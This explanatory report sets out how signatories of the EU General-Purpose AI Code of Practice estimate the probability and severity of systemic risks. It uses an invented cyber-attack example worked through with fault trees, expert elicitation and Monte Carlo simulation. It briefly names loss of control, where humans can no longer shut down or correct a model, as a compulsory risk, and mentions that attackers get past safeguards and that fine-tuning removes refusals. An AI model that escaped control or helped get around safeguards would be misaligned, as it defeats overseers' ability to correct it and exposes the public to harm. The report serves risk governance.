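# Estimating the probability and severity of systemic risks under the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

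## What the duty is and whom it binds

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary document that developers of AI models can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. The longest of its three chapters, on safety and security ("the Code" from here on), came out on 10 July 2025. It covers only the most capable general-purpose models. General-purpose models can perform many different tasks, and other companies can build them into their own products. A developer that signs the Code agrees to estimate the probability and severity of harm from each large-scale risk its model poses, and to go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable. The estimate may be a number or a word such as "moderate". Neither the Act nor the Code specifies what level of risk is too high.

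### Risk and systemic risk in the AI Act

Article 3(2) of the Act defines risk as a combination of two things, the probability that harm will occur and how severe it would be (European Commission, *Article 3*). The Act does not further explain probability, severity or combination. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) argue in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that all three can be read in more than one way, and that the method of combination affects the result most. In a hypothetical case, a one-in-a-thousand chance of €10 billion of damage and a one-in-ten chance of €100 million both give an expected loss of €10 million. Multiplying probability by severity ranks the two equally, but considering severity first, which is how Gasiola and colleagues read the Act, ranks the rarer and larger loss higher. They found no method of calculation in the Commission's impact assessment for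 the Act or in its later guidelines. Their article is mostly about AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, but the same definition of risk applies to general-purpose models.

Article 55 of the AI Act covers systemic risk, which Article 3(65) defines as a risk that is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale across the value chain (roughly, the companies that build on a model and the people who use the results). The impact may come from the model's reach or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

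High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed what the most advanced models can do, so the threshold rises as models improve. According to the European Commission's questions and answers on the Code, the law also currently presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, put GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in this category in July 2025, and newer models have since overtaken all four.

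Article 55(1) of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate the model, address its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model and its physical infrastructure secure. The second duty, in point (b), is to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources", whether the risks stem from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it. Point (a) requires evaluations to use protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, but point (b) has no equivalent standard. It does not specify a method or a level at which a risk becomes too high, and it does not contain the word "estimate".

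### Who wrote the Code and who has signed it

The AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises providers of general-purpose models, appointed thirteen independent experts to lead the drafting of the three chapters. According to the Commission, the process began in July 2024, drew more than 1,400 participants from industry, academia, civil society and member states, and produced over 1,600 written submissions in three rounds of consultation. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) divides the work on systemic risk into ten commitments, each with one or more numbered measures. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, later confirmed the three chapters as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Commission's own finding allowed for later monitoring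 and adaptation.

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies as signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign in July 2025 and still had not signed a year later, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either.

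The list of signatories is only a rough guide to who has taken on the Code's duties. Few providers make models that fall under Article 55, and the European Commission says in its answers on signing that the others may choose whether to sign the chapter. The Commission also publishes a signatory's name only if the signatory agrees. As for the companies that matter most here, the Commission says that "most of the relevant providers" have signed.

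### What a signature does

Signing the Code mainly changes how the AI Office supervises a company. The European Commission has said that it will focus on checking whether signatories follow the Code, and that they will benefit from greater trust. A signatory may withdraw at any time. The Commission also says that the Code creates no obligations of its own and that the binding duty remains the one in Article 55.

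Under Article 55(2) of the AI Act, providers "may rely on" codes of practice to demonstrate compliance until there is a European harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that European standards bodies adopt at the Commission's request. Article 55(2) gives a "presumption of conformity" only to providers that follow such a standard, meaning that regulators assume they comply with the Act. CSET mistakenly described this presumption as the advantage of following the Code.

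Samwald and colleagues state in the Code's first objective that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". That sentence alone does not rule out a presumption of conformity, since a rebuttable presumption would also fall short of conclusive evidence. The wording of Article 55(2) rules one out. Mishcon de Reya's *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025), a law firm's note from the month the Code was published, also says the Code provides no presumption of conformity.

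Without a presumption of conformity, a signatory that has followed every step of the Code may still have to defend its risk estimate as a real assessment under Article 55(1)(b), rather than wait for the AI Office to prove the estimate inadequate.

A provider that does not sign the Code has the same duty and must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. According to the Commission, it has to report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the Code's measures. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how the provider works. The Code is therefore likely to be a standard of comparison for Meta, which has not signed, if Meta places a model with systemic risk on the EU market.

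### When the duties apply

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. For the first year the European Commission could not enforce them, and it promised to treat signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. Its enforcement powers, including fines, began on 2 August 2026. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026 and reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

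None of these dates has moved. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, gave companies more time to comply with the rules on high-risk AI systems. It did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models, as the law firm Steptoe points out.

The Code appears unchanged since its drafters finished it in July 2025. The AI Office must review it at least every two years, and signatories would be invited to sign any new version. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal study from 28 October, still interprets the existing measures on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. There is also no sign of a harmonised standard for Article 55. According to Mätzler in December 2026, the AI Office expects providers to have either signed the Code or complied with its three chapters another way.

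### The order of the work

Before any single model comes the Framework, a standing document in which the signatory describes how it assesses and reduces systemic risks and how it will decide whether they are acceptable. The signatory must have it approved internally at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, and must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. For each model, Samwald and colleagues then prescribe this sequence:

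1. Identify the systemic risks (Measure 2.1). The signatory lists risks that could stem from the model, examines their nature and sources, and works out which are systemic.
2. Write risk scenarios (Measure 2.2), which are descriptions of ways in which each risk might come about.
3. Gather information that does not depend on the model (Measure 3.1), for instance from research literature, incident databases, forecasts and interviews with experts.
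4. Evaluate the model (Measure 3.2). Methods include benchmarks, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw harmful behaviour out of the model) and human uplift studies, which measure how much more people can do with the model's help.
5. Model the risk (Measure 3.3), that is, set out the pathways from the model to the harm, starting from the scenarios.
6. Estimate the probability and severity of the harm (Measure 3.4).
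7. Decide whether the risks are acceptable (Measure 4.1), each one and all together, by criteria that the signatory has set in its Framework and with a safety margin for error and change.
8. Proceed or do not proceed (Measure 4.2). If the risks are not acceptable, the signatory must withhold or restrict the model as necessary, add safeguards, and go through identification, analysis and decision again.
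9. Report to the AI Office (Commitment 7). The Model Report, due before the model goes on the market, contains the risk estimates and a detailed justification for proceeding.

The drafters expected the analytical steps, from gathering information to estimating risk, to overlap and sometimes repeat. For example, a signatory that finds a weak point in its risk model may need to run another evaluation. A signatory must complete the full process at least once before placing a model on the market, but need not redo parts of an earlier assessment that still apply. Lighter evaluations and monitoring continue throughout the model's life.

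Signatories have some discretion over which risks they put through this process, but four are compulsory. In Samwald and colleagues' wording, slightly condensed, they are:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, from enabling attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials;
- loss of control, where humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, from enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure;
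- harmful manipulation, from enabling the strategic distortion of what large populations or high-stakes decision-makers believe or do.

For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and for cyber risks, "enabling" an attack includes making it significantly easier for malicious actors to attempt or significantly more damaging. A signatory must analyse and estimate each of the four risks, even one it thinks its model does not pose.

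Beyond the four compulsory risks, the signatory must look for further systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The drafters' examples range from major accidents to the concentration of power. Under the Code, threats to fundamental rights are a category in which signatories must search, and the signatory must determine whether a particular model poses a systemic risk of that kind. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), a European Commission press release, lists "threats to fundamental rights" alongside the four compulsory risks as though they were a fifth.

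### The wording of Measure 3.4

The Code states the duty to estimate in one sentence: "Signatories will estimate the probability and severity of harm for the systemic risk." This wording is firmer than in other parts of the Code, where Samwald and colleagues wrote that signatories "may" do something or will use "best efforts". Signatories must estimate both probability and severity, so a finding that a model could help with an attack does not meet the measure unless it comes with estimates of how likely and how damaging the attack would be.

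Signatories must use "at least state-of-the-art risk estimation methods" and take into account what they have learned from identifying and analysing the risk and from serious incidents. The glossary defines state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". It defines best practice as what providers of models with systemic risk accept as the best way to assess and reduce systemic risks. Under these definitions, a signatory cannot defend a method merely by showing that its competitors use it.

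The Code more often uses an easier standard, "appropriate", which means suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. Best practice can be enough to meet it. Risk scenarios need only be appropriate in number and detail, but the method of estimation must be at the forefront.

Under the Code, an estimate may be expressed as a risk score, a risk matrix, a probability distribution or in "other adequate formats", and it may be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative. The Code's glossary does not define "adequate". Samwald and colleagues give three examples: a one-word score such as "moderate" or "critical"; a matrix in words, with probability "unlikely" and impact "high"; and a matrix in numbers, with a percentage range for probability and a range in euros for damage.

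Together, the sentences allow a signatory to give the AI Office a one-word estimate, provided the signatory used a state-of-the-art method to produce it. It is hard to tell from the Code which methods qualify. The drafters listed example methods for gathering information and evaluating models, but for estimation they gave only examples of what a finished estimate can look like.

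## Defining the harm to be estimated

The probability of harm depends on how the harmful event is defined. Gasiola and colleagues illustrate this with a weather forecast. A 40% chance of rain can mean that it rained at some point on 40% of similar past days, or that rain will fall for about 40% of the day, in which case some rain is almost certain. Estimates of harm from AI can be ambiguous in the same way. The chance that one interaction with a model causes harm is usually tiny, but the chance that at least one interaction causes harm during a year can be large. If a billion interactions a year each had an independent one-in-a-billion chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harmful interaction would be about 63%.

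Measure 3.4 does not specify the event whose probability is to be estimated. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald et al.) sets no minimum size of harm and no period in which it would occur, so the signatory, which has an interest in the result, has to choose both. Gasiola and colleagues call it "risk hacking" when a company chooses whichever interpretation suits it, and they recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations. In *Regulating Uncertainty*, Carey (2025) traces the problem to the Act, which in Carey's view turns systemic risk into a flexible but uncertain legal category.

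### A vague event and a checkable one

If a signatory reports a low probability of "serious cyber misuse" before releasing a model, nobody could later show that the estimate was wrong, because nobody could say whether the event had happened. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contains a useful test for risk thresholds: several evaluators with access to the same resources should reach the same determination. A hypothetical event that passes this test more easily is an attack on EU critical infrastructure that causes at least €500 million in damage in the next 12 months.

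| Question | "Serious cyber misuse" | The invented example |
|---|---|---|
| What has to happen? | Unclear: a phishing email and a blackout could both count | At least one cyber attack on critical infrastructure |
| How large must the harm be? | "Serious" has no threshold | €500 million or more from a single attack |
| By when? | No end date, so the estimate never fails | Within 12 months of the estimate |
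| Where? | Anywhere, or nowhere in particular | Infrastructure located in the EU |

Even the second version needs some of its terms defined. In the example, damage means repair costs and lost output, and a coordinated campaign against several operators counts as one attack. "Critical infrastructure" is used as defined in Article 3(62) of the Act, which refers to a 2022 EU directive on the resilience of critical entities.

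### Size, period and place

Lowering the damage threshold raises the probability of meeting it, so a signatory can change its estimate without learning anything new about its model. A single threshold also gives little information about the worst cases, since an attack costing €500 million and one costing €50 billion can both meet it. To show the difference, a signatory needs to estimate probabilities for several thresholds or a full probability distribution.

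Another choice is whether to measure the damage from a single attack or the total over a year. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) aims for statements of the form "X% probability of more than $Y in annual cyber damages". A hundred attacks costing €10 million each would exceed an annual threshold of €500 million, but none would count in the invented example. An annual total is better for harms that are individually small and very frequent.

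The period matters just as much, because a 2% probability in one year becomes about 18% over ten years if the yearly risk stays constant, which is a poor assumption for AI. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act tacitly assumes fairly stable risk profiles after deployment, and that this assumption is less likely to hold for agents, which act and adapt with little human oversight. Twelve months is a reasonable choice under the Code because a signatory's assessment of its Framework must already consider how its models will be developed and used over the next 12 months.

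The law gives more direction on place. Article 55(1)(b) of the AI Act concerns risks "at Union level", so a worldwide probability is not enough by itself. But an attack outside the EU can cause harm inside it, as when an attack on a data centre abroad shuts down hospitals in the EU. The invented example would exclude that attack if the hospitals themselves were not attacked. A signatory worried about such cases would define the place by where the damage occurs.

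### Which versions and copies count

A company may offer one model in several versions, with different tools, safeguards or fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose). In the Code's glossary, "model" generally means, for risk assessment, all the versions that together make up the systemic risk. These include the most advanced versions, their counterparts with few or no safeguards, and the widely used ones. An estimate that covers only the most restricted public version would therefore be too narrow.

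The glossary does not cover other companies' models, although the Code lists interactions with other models as a possible source of risk. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) distinguishes failures of a single widely used model from correlated failures of several models, which can occur, for example, when developers train them on similar data. A single signatory's estimate is unlikely to fully capture the risk of correlated failures.

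On the most natural reading of the Code, the harm to be estimated includes harm from stolen copies of a model. Under Commitment 6, signatories must protect their models so that the risks from theft and unauthorised release are acceptable, and they can hardly judge that without estimating those risks. This security duty does not apply to a model less capable than one whose parameters anyone can already download.

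The Code is less explicit about modified copies. Samwald and colleagues list "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" among the sources of systemic risk, along with the way the company releases the model. According to the European Commission, those who modify or fine-tune a model become providers only in exceptional cases. So if the original provider leaves modified copies out of its estimate, often nobody else will have a duty to include them. The invented example counts harm from both stolen and modified copies.

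### Total risk and added risk

Cyber attacks on infrastructure would happen without any new model. The total risk is the risk from all causes once the model is on the market. The added risk is the total minus the risk there would be without the model. The event in the invented example is defined without reference to AI, which makes it easier to check, because an investigator can establish that an attack caused €500 million of damage without proving which tools the attackers used. The added risk is harder to check because nobody can observe the same 12 months without the model.

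The Code's wording suggests estimating the risk that a model adds. The Code refers throughout to risks "stemming from the model", and a model can make attacks "significantly easier" only in comparison with something else. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* interprets the Act similarly. On its reading, a risk is specific to high-impact capabilities only if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models than in less advanced ones. A risk that is high but roughly equal in both would not be systemic, a result the article criticises.

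The estimate of added risk depends on the baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers variously compare their models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous models or their competitors' models. If the baseline moves up with each release, every model can appear to add little risk while the total keeps rising, which the paper calls a "boiling frog" dynamic. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) raises the same objection to comparing models with earlier AI systems instead of with people working without AI.

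For example, under its framework, Microsoft considers the extra capability a model provides over tools already available, including open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) objects that this makes Microsoft's risk assessment depend on how much risk other companies tolerate.

There is still good reason to compare a model with what is already available. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that a model adds minimal risk if it only replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible. It also warns that a comparison on release day does not establish how much harm could follow, since later fine-tuning can weaken the model's protections.

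Substitute models also cause a problem. Suppose two companies release equally capable models in the same month and an attacker could use either. Withdrawing only one would barely change the likelihood of an attack, so each model's added risk is close to zero, even if the two together make attacks much more likely. A signatory would therefore do well to report the total risk, the added risk and the baseline.

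In the invented example, the baseline is the same 12 months without the signatory's model but with every other model and tool still available. Murray and colleagues start from the risk without any AI models and estimate how much AI raises it. Their baseline does not gradually rise as new models are released, but it does not isolate the effect of one company's model.

### With safeguards or without

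Safeguards such as refusals and output filters can greatly reduce the probability of misuse, but they can fail. The Model Report must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk with the model "fully elicited". Elicitation means bringing out everything a model can do, for instance through fine-tuning, better prompts, extra tools or more computing time. Under the Code, evaluators must at least match the skill of the attackers in the relevant risk scenario.

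Fine-tuning can remove many refusals, but a fully elicited model is not quite the same as a model without safeguards. The difference between the estimates with and without safeguards indicates how heavily the signatory relies on them. The Code does not specify which estimate Measure 3.4 requires, so a signatory that gives only one has to state which it is. In the invented example, the main estimate is for the model with its safeguards as released, and it includes the chance that attackers get around them.

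### Units of severity

The invented example measures severity in euros, which suits damage to infrastructure but leaves out other losses. An attack that causes €50 million of damage and kills 20 hospital patients would fall below the threshold, while one that causes €600 million of damage and hurts nobody would exceed it. Combining deaths, financial losses and the number of people affected into a single measure requires deciding how many euros a life is worth.

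Reversibility also needs separate treatment, because a week-long power outage and the permanent loss of a public archive might cost the same in euros. Samwald and colleagues list "difficult or impossible to reverse" among the characteristics that can contribute to a systemic risk.

EU rules on serious incidents do not supply a common unit. Article 3(49) of the Act covers four kinds of harm:

- death or serious harm to health;
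- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The definition provides no way to weigh one kind of harm against another. Even a single kind of harm may have several measures. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the criteria for harm to property in guidance on reporting incidents with high-risk AI systems are its economic impact, the cultural significance of what was damaged, and how permanent the damage is.

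Harms to rights and democracy are the hardest to measure in a single unit. Courts sometimes award money for them. Gasiola and colleagues cite a case in which an EU court ordered the Commission to pay one person €400 for an unlawful transfer of personal data. But if the data were used to manipulate an election, multiplying €400 by the number of people affected would miss much of the harm, including the damage to the fairness of the vote and to public trust in the result, which have no market price. The Commission's impact assessment for the Act concluded that effects on fundamental rights could not be quantified, at least not in money.

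Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking such harms on an ordinal scale, for example from low to very high. A ranking doesn't show how much worse one harm is than another, so it cannot by itself support a calculation of expected loss. Someone must also decide the ranking. *Delegated Powers, Political Choices*, a post on the constitutional law blog I-CONnect, argues that deciding when a public interest justifies interfering with a fundamental right involves political choices, which EU risk regulation may leave to the people managing the risk. A signatory can reduce the problem by reporting the parts of a harm separately, such as how many people a manipulation campaign reached and whether a court annulled the vote.

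### Scenarios, pathways and sources

Measure 2.2 of the Code helps signatories make these choices by requiring risk scenarios for each systemic risk. In the invented example, one scenario might involve a criminal group with moderate technical skill using the model to attack an electricity network operator. The attackers' skill needs to be explicit. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* finds that companies often fail to specify whether their thresholds assume a novice or an expert, and warns that tests may underestimate the risk if they don't adequately account for experts.

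Risk modelling under Measure 3.3 then turns the scenario into a pathway. The group decides to attack, gets useful help from the model despite its safeguards, finds a weakness in the operator's systems, breaks in, and causes at least €500 million of damage before the operator can stop it. The estimate has to address each step separately.

Appendix 1.3 lists possible sources of risk to check against the pathway. Some concern the model, such as its offensive cyber capabilities, its tendency to use them harmfully and its access to tools. Others are external, including the number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors and the vulnerability of their potential targets.

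### What model evaluations measure

Most model evaluations address only the part of the pathway that concerns the model, measuring what it can do, or tends to do, in a test. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), an external study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, mainly argues that high capability does not necessarily mean high risk. A model behind the frontier may still pose a risk if it has dangerous tendencies or reaches many users.

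Safety benchmarks test for harmful behaviour directly, which brings their scores closer to risk estimates, but the two are still different. Vanschoren reports that many models fail more than 10% of the time on AILuminate, a benchmark that tests resistance to prompts designed to draw out dangerous or illegal behaviour. That figure is a share of test prompts, and it doesn't measure how likely an attack on a power grid is or how much damage one would do. Vanschoren also found that many safety benchmarks were immature and covered few risks, with those for cybersecurity further developed than those for manipulation or loss of control, and concluded that a simple numerical score would not give a complete risk profile. The study used the third draft of the Code, but test scores differ from risk estimates in the same way under the final text.

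Scores also depend on how researchers combine them. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le et al., 2026) sorted 19 public benchmarks by the Code's four compulsory risks and evaluated 18 models. The models' scores fell by 14 to 37 points when it used worst-case results instead of averages.

The Code requires evaluations to have external validity, meaning that their results can serve as a proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test. Better tests would help estimate harm, but even a perfect test of behaviour would not measure how many people will attempt an attack or how well their targets can defend themselves. Human uplift studies come closer to measuring harm, but they still measure performance on a task.

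An evaluation score is useful for the estimate when it informs a particular step in the pathway, such as the chance that a moderately skilled group finds a working way into the operator's network. Murray and colleagues do this in a separate stage of their method, where they choose indicators such as benchmarks and then map the results onto the quantities in the risk model.

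## Making a numerical estimate

To estimate a risk numerically, an analyst has to judge how often a chain of events starts that could end in harm, how likely the chain is to reach that end, and how much harm would result. Murray and colleagues, of the research organisation SaferAI, adapted this structure from older fields of risk management into a procedure for AI. In outline, the analyst splits the chain into stages, gives each stage a value, combines the values, carries their uncertainty through to the result, and tests which value affects it most.

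The example shows the arithmetic with invented numbers. The event is still a cyber attack that causes at least €500 million of damage to EU critical infrastructure within 12 months.

### Splitting the scenario into stages

Safety engineers commonly use one of two diagrams. A fault tree starts from the harm and works back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. An event tree starts from a first event, such as a break-in, and branches forward to the possible outcomes.

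If every cause in a fault tree is necessary, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. If either of two independent causes is enough, the combined probability is P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B). For example, if a phishing email gets an attacker in 10% of the time and a stolen password works 5% of the time, an attacker who tries both gets in 14.5% of the time.

The invented example has four main inputs:

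- the number of serious attempts a year;
- the share of attempts in which attackers get the model's help despite its safeguards;
- the chance that an attempt succeeds, with and without that help;
- the share of successful attacks that reach the damage threshold.

An analyst could split the chance of success further. Suppose unaided attackers have a 40% chance of getting into an operator's office network, a 25% chance of crossing from there to the systems that control the grid, and a 20% chance of causing serious disruption before anyone stops them. Multiplying these gives a 2% chance of success. If the model's help raised them to 50%, 40% and 25%, the product would be 5%, so moderate help at each step would make success two and a half times as likely.

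How finely to split an attack into steps is a matter of judgement. Murray and colleagues point out that small steps are easier to estimate and to match to a particular benchmark. But a list of small steps misses routes nobody thought of, which an expert answering a broader question ("will this group get in?") might have allowed for. Experts may also picture different methods for the same small step, so their combined answers can describe an attack that makes no sense as a whole. SaferAI stops splitting once an expert can reasonably estimate the step, and leaves out steps attackers could do without.

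### Giving each stage a value

Past incidents are the natural source for the number of attempts, but an analyst still has to infer a great deal from them. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) estimated the number of groups that carry out one type of ransomware attack on medium-sized companies. They started from an assumed 700 affiliates, the gangs that rent ransomware from its developers, and took about 200 of them to be skilled groups of ten or so people. They then assumed that 40% of those groups target medium-sized companies, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those break in through a software vulnerability. That left about 10 groups, with a plausible range of 1 to 40.

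The number of attacks per group was also hard to estimate. The team calculated 150 a year from the working time available to a group, 350 from known successes, and 400 from the income a group would need to stay motivated. They settled on 200. The figure of 350 assumes that about 10% of attacks succeed, so a mistake about the success rate would also affect the estimated number of attacks.

Evaluations can inform the stages that depend on the AI model. Human uplift studies come closest to what the analyst needs, but Murray and colleagues use benchmarks instead, because uplift studies are expensive and go out of date along with the model they tested. Nobody has data linking benchmark scores to the probabilities in a risk model, so experts estimate those probabilities from the scores.

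Repeated testing gives more reliable estimates when failures are random. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes certifying AI systems by making many small random changes to an input and calculating an upper limit on the failure rate. Levy and Perl do not claim that their tools cover deliberate attacks. Attackers look for prompts that get past a model's safeguards, so the failure rate on random prompts is a poor estimate of the share of attackers who will get help.

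### Asking experts

Structured expert elicitation is a set procedure for turning experts' judgement into numbers. SaferAI uses the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Experts first answer alone, then discuss their answers as a group, then answer alone again. The discussion is for clearing up misunderstandings and sharing evidence, and the experts don't have to agree at the end. The organisers combine the second answers mathematically.

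For each quantity, an expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence, as a percentage, that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. Asking for the confidence level separately is meant to reduce overconfidence, since people asked for a 90% range tend to make it too narrow.

In an early trial, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked cybersecurity experts to estimate the chance that attackers could create and deploy the malware for an attack on a large company, which is one step in such an attack. The experts started from a 25% chance of success without AI. They then considered five tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of hacking puzzles. The fastest human teams had taken between 7 minutes and five and a half hours to solve these tasks.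 For each task, the experts estimated the chance of success if it was the hardest one the attackers' model could solve.

The experts put the chance at 30% to 35% with the models of early 2025, and at 40% to 65% with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. Only seven of the twenty people invited answered every question, and the organisers discarded answers from two who had misread what they were asked. The experts had 15 minutes per task and saw the tasks in order of difficulty, which some said had nudged their estimates upwards.

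The disagreement was more informative than the averages. The organisers had split the experts into two groups. For a puzzle that took the fastest humans about four hours, final answers in one group ranged from 55% to 60%, while the two experts remaining in the other group both said 33%. The first group reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skill and would gain a lot from a model that could do such work. The second group thought the puzzles were too tidy to be good evidence about real malware development, which involves many connected problems, and that few criminals would know how to use a model well. An experiment with people attempting realistic tasks might settle this disagreement, but more puzzles of the same kind would not.

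Participants also asked how well defended the target was, how long the attackers had, and whether the model could solve each puzzle every time or only once, all of which the scenario should have specified.

### Combining the stages

In the invented example, there are 20 attempts a year. Attempts succeed 2% of the time without the model's help and 5% with it. Attackers get past the safeguards in 40% of attempts, and in the rest they have the same 2% chance as without the model. The average chance of success is therefore 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 2%, or 3.2%. One success in ten causes at least €500 million of damage.

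| Invented example | Without the model | With the model and its safeguards | With the model and no safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Average chance of success | 2% | 3.2% | 5% |
| Successes that reach €500 million | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Expected events a year | 0.040 | 0.064 | 0.100 |
| Chance of at least one event in the year | 3.9% | 6.2% | 9.5% |

Multiplying the first three rows gives the rate, which is the expected number of events a year. The chance of at least one event in a year is 1 − e^(−rate), where e is about 2.718. This formula assumes that events occur independently and at a steady rate. If a single flaw in widely used equipment could lead to several disasters in one year and none in most others, the chance of at least one event in a year would be lower for the same rate.

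The added rate is 0.064 − 0.040 = 0.024 attacks a year, or one extra attack of this size about every 42 years. Without safeguards, the added rate would be 0.060 a year, so the safeguards remove 60% of the added risk, provided the 40% figure is right.

The example leaves out the possibility that a helpful model could attract more attackers. If its release raised the number of attempts from 20 to 30, the total rate would be 0.096 and the added rate would be 0.056, more than twice the added rate if attempts stayed at 20.

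Plain multiplication can also give the wrong answer when stages depend on each other. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at each of two steps 80% of the time, while the other half succeed 20% of the time. The average success rate is 50% at each step, and multiplying the averages gives 25%. The correct probability of passing both steps is 34%, because most attackers who pass the first step are skilled.

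A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each point stands for an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity affects the probability of another. In SaferAI's networks, arrows run from the model's benchmark results to the factors they help estimate, so a more capable model changes several factors at once. The experts estimate the chance of each step assuming that the attackers have completed the previous one.

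### Carrying the uncertainty through

The added rate of 0.024 depends on uncertain inputs. If the success rate with the model's help could be anywhere from 3% to 10%, the added rate could be anywhere from 0.008 to 0.064, an eightfold range, even with the other inputs held fixed.

Suppose the other inputs could also be half or double their stated values. With every input at its low end, the added rate would be 0.001, and with every input at its high end, it would be 0.512. This range is too wide to be useful, and it is misleading because the inputs are unlikely to all be at the same extreme.

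Monte Carlo simulation deals with this by drawing a random value for each input from its range, with more likely values drawn more often, and calculating the result. A computer repeats this many thousands of times. The spread of the results shows which outcomes are likely and which would require several inputs to turn out badly at once. If high values of two inputs tend to go together, the simulation has to reflect that, or the range of results will be too narrow. SaferAI takes all the inputs for each run from the same expert, so that if an expert is generally pessimistic, all the inputs in that run reflect it.

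An analyst who multiplies best guesses will often underestimate the expected harm, and simulation corrects this too. Many inputs have a long upper tail, so their average is higher than their most likely value. For quantities such as the number of attackers, SaferAI uses a distribution whose average is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. If the invented number of attempts were most likely 20 but could be as low as 10 or as high as 60, the average would be 25, and the added rate would be 0.030 instead of 0.024.

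### Finding the input that matters most

The simplest test changes one input at a time and leaves the rest alone.

| Input in the invented example | Range tried | Total rate | Added rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 10 to 40 | 0.032 to 0.128 | 0.012 to 0.048 |
| Attempts that get past safeguards | 20% to 80% | 0.052 to 0.088 | 0.012 to 0.048 |
| Success rate with the model's help | 3% to 10% | 0.048 to 0.104 | 0.008 to 0.064 |
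| Successes that reach €500 million | 5% to 20% | 0.032 to 0.128 | 0.012 to 0.048 |

The number of attempts and the share that cause huge damage matter most for the total rate, but the signatory learns little about either by testing its model. The success rate with help matters most for the added rate, because the added risk depends on the gap between this rate and the unaided 2%. Lowering the rate with help from 5% to 3% cuts the gap from three percentage points to one. A signatory with money for one more study would do best to measure how much the model helps attackers at the hardest steps.

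The results of this kind of test depend on the ranges chosen, so an input may look unimportant only because its range was too narrow. Changing one input at a time also misses the effect of inputs changing together, so SaferAI ran a more thorough test on its simulations. It found that all four main factors in its cyber models contributed about equally to the uncertainty, and that knowing any one of them exactly would not have been enough to explain the spread.

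### Published models of cyber attacks

SaferAI's December 2025 report is the most detailed attempt so far to apply the whole procedure. Murray and colleagues modelled nine kinds of cyber attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per success. They calculated the chance of success by combining steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 tactics.

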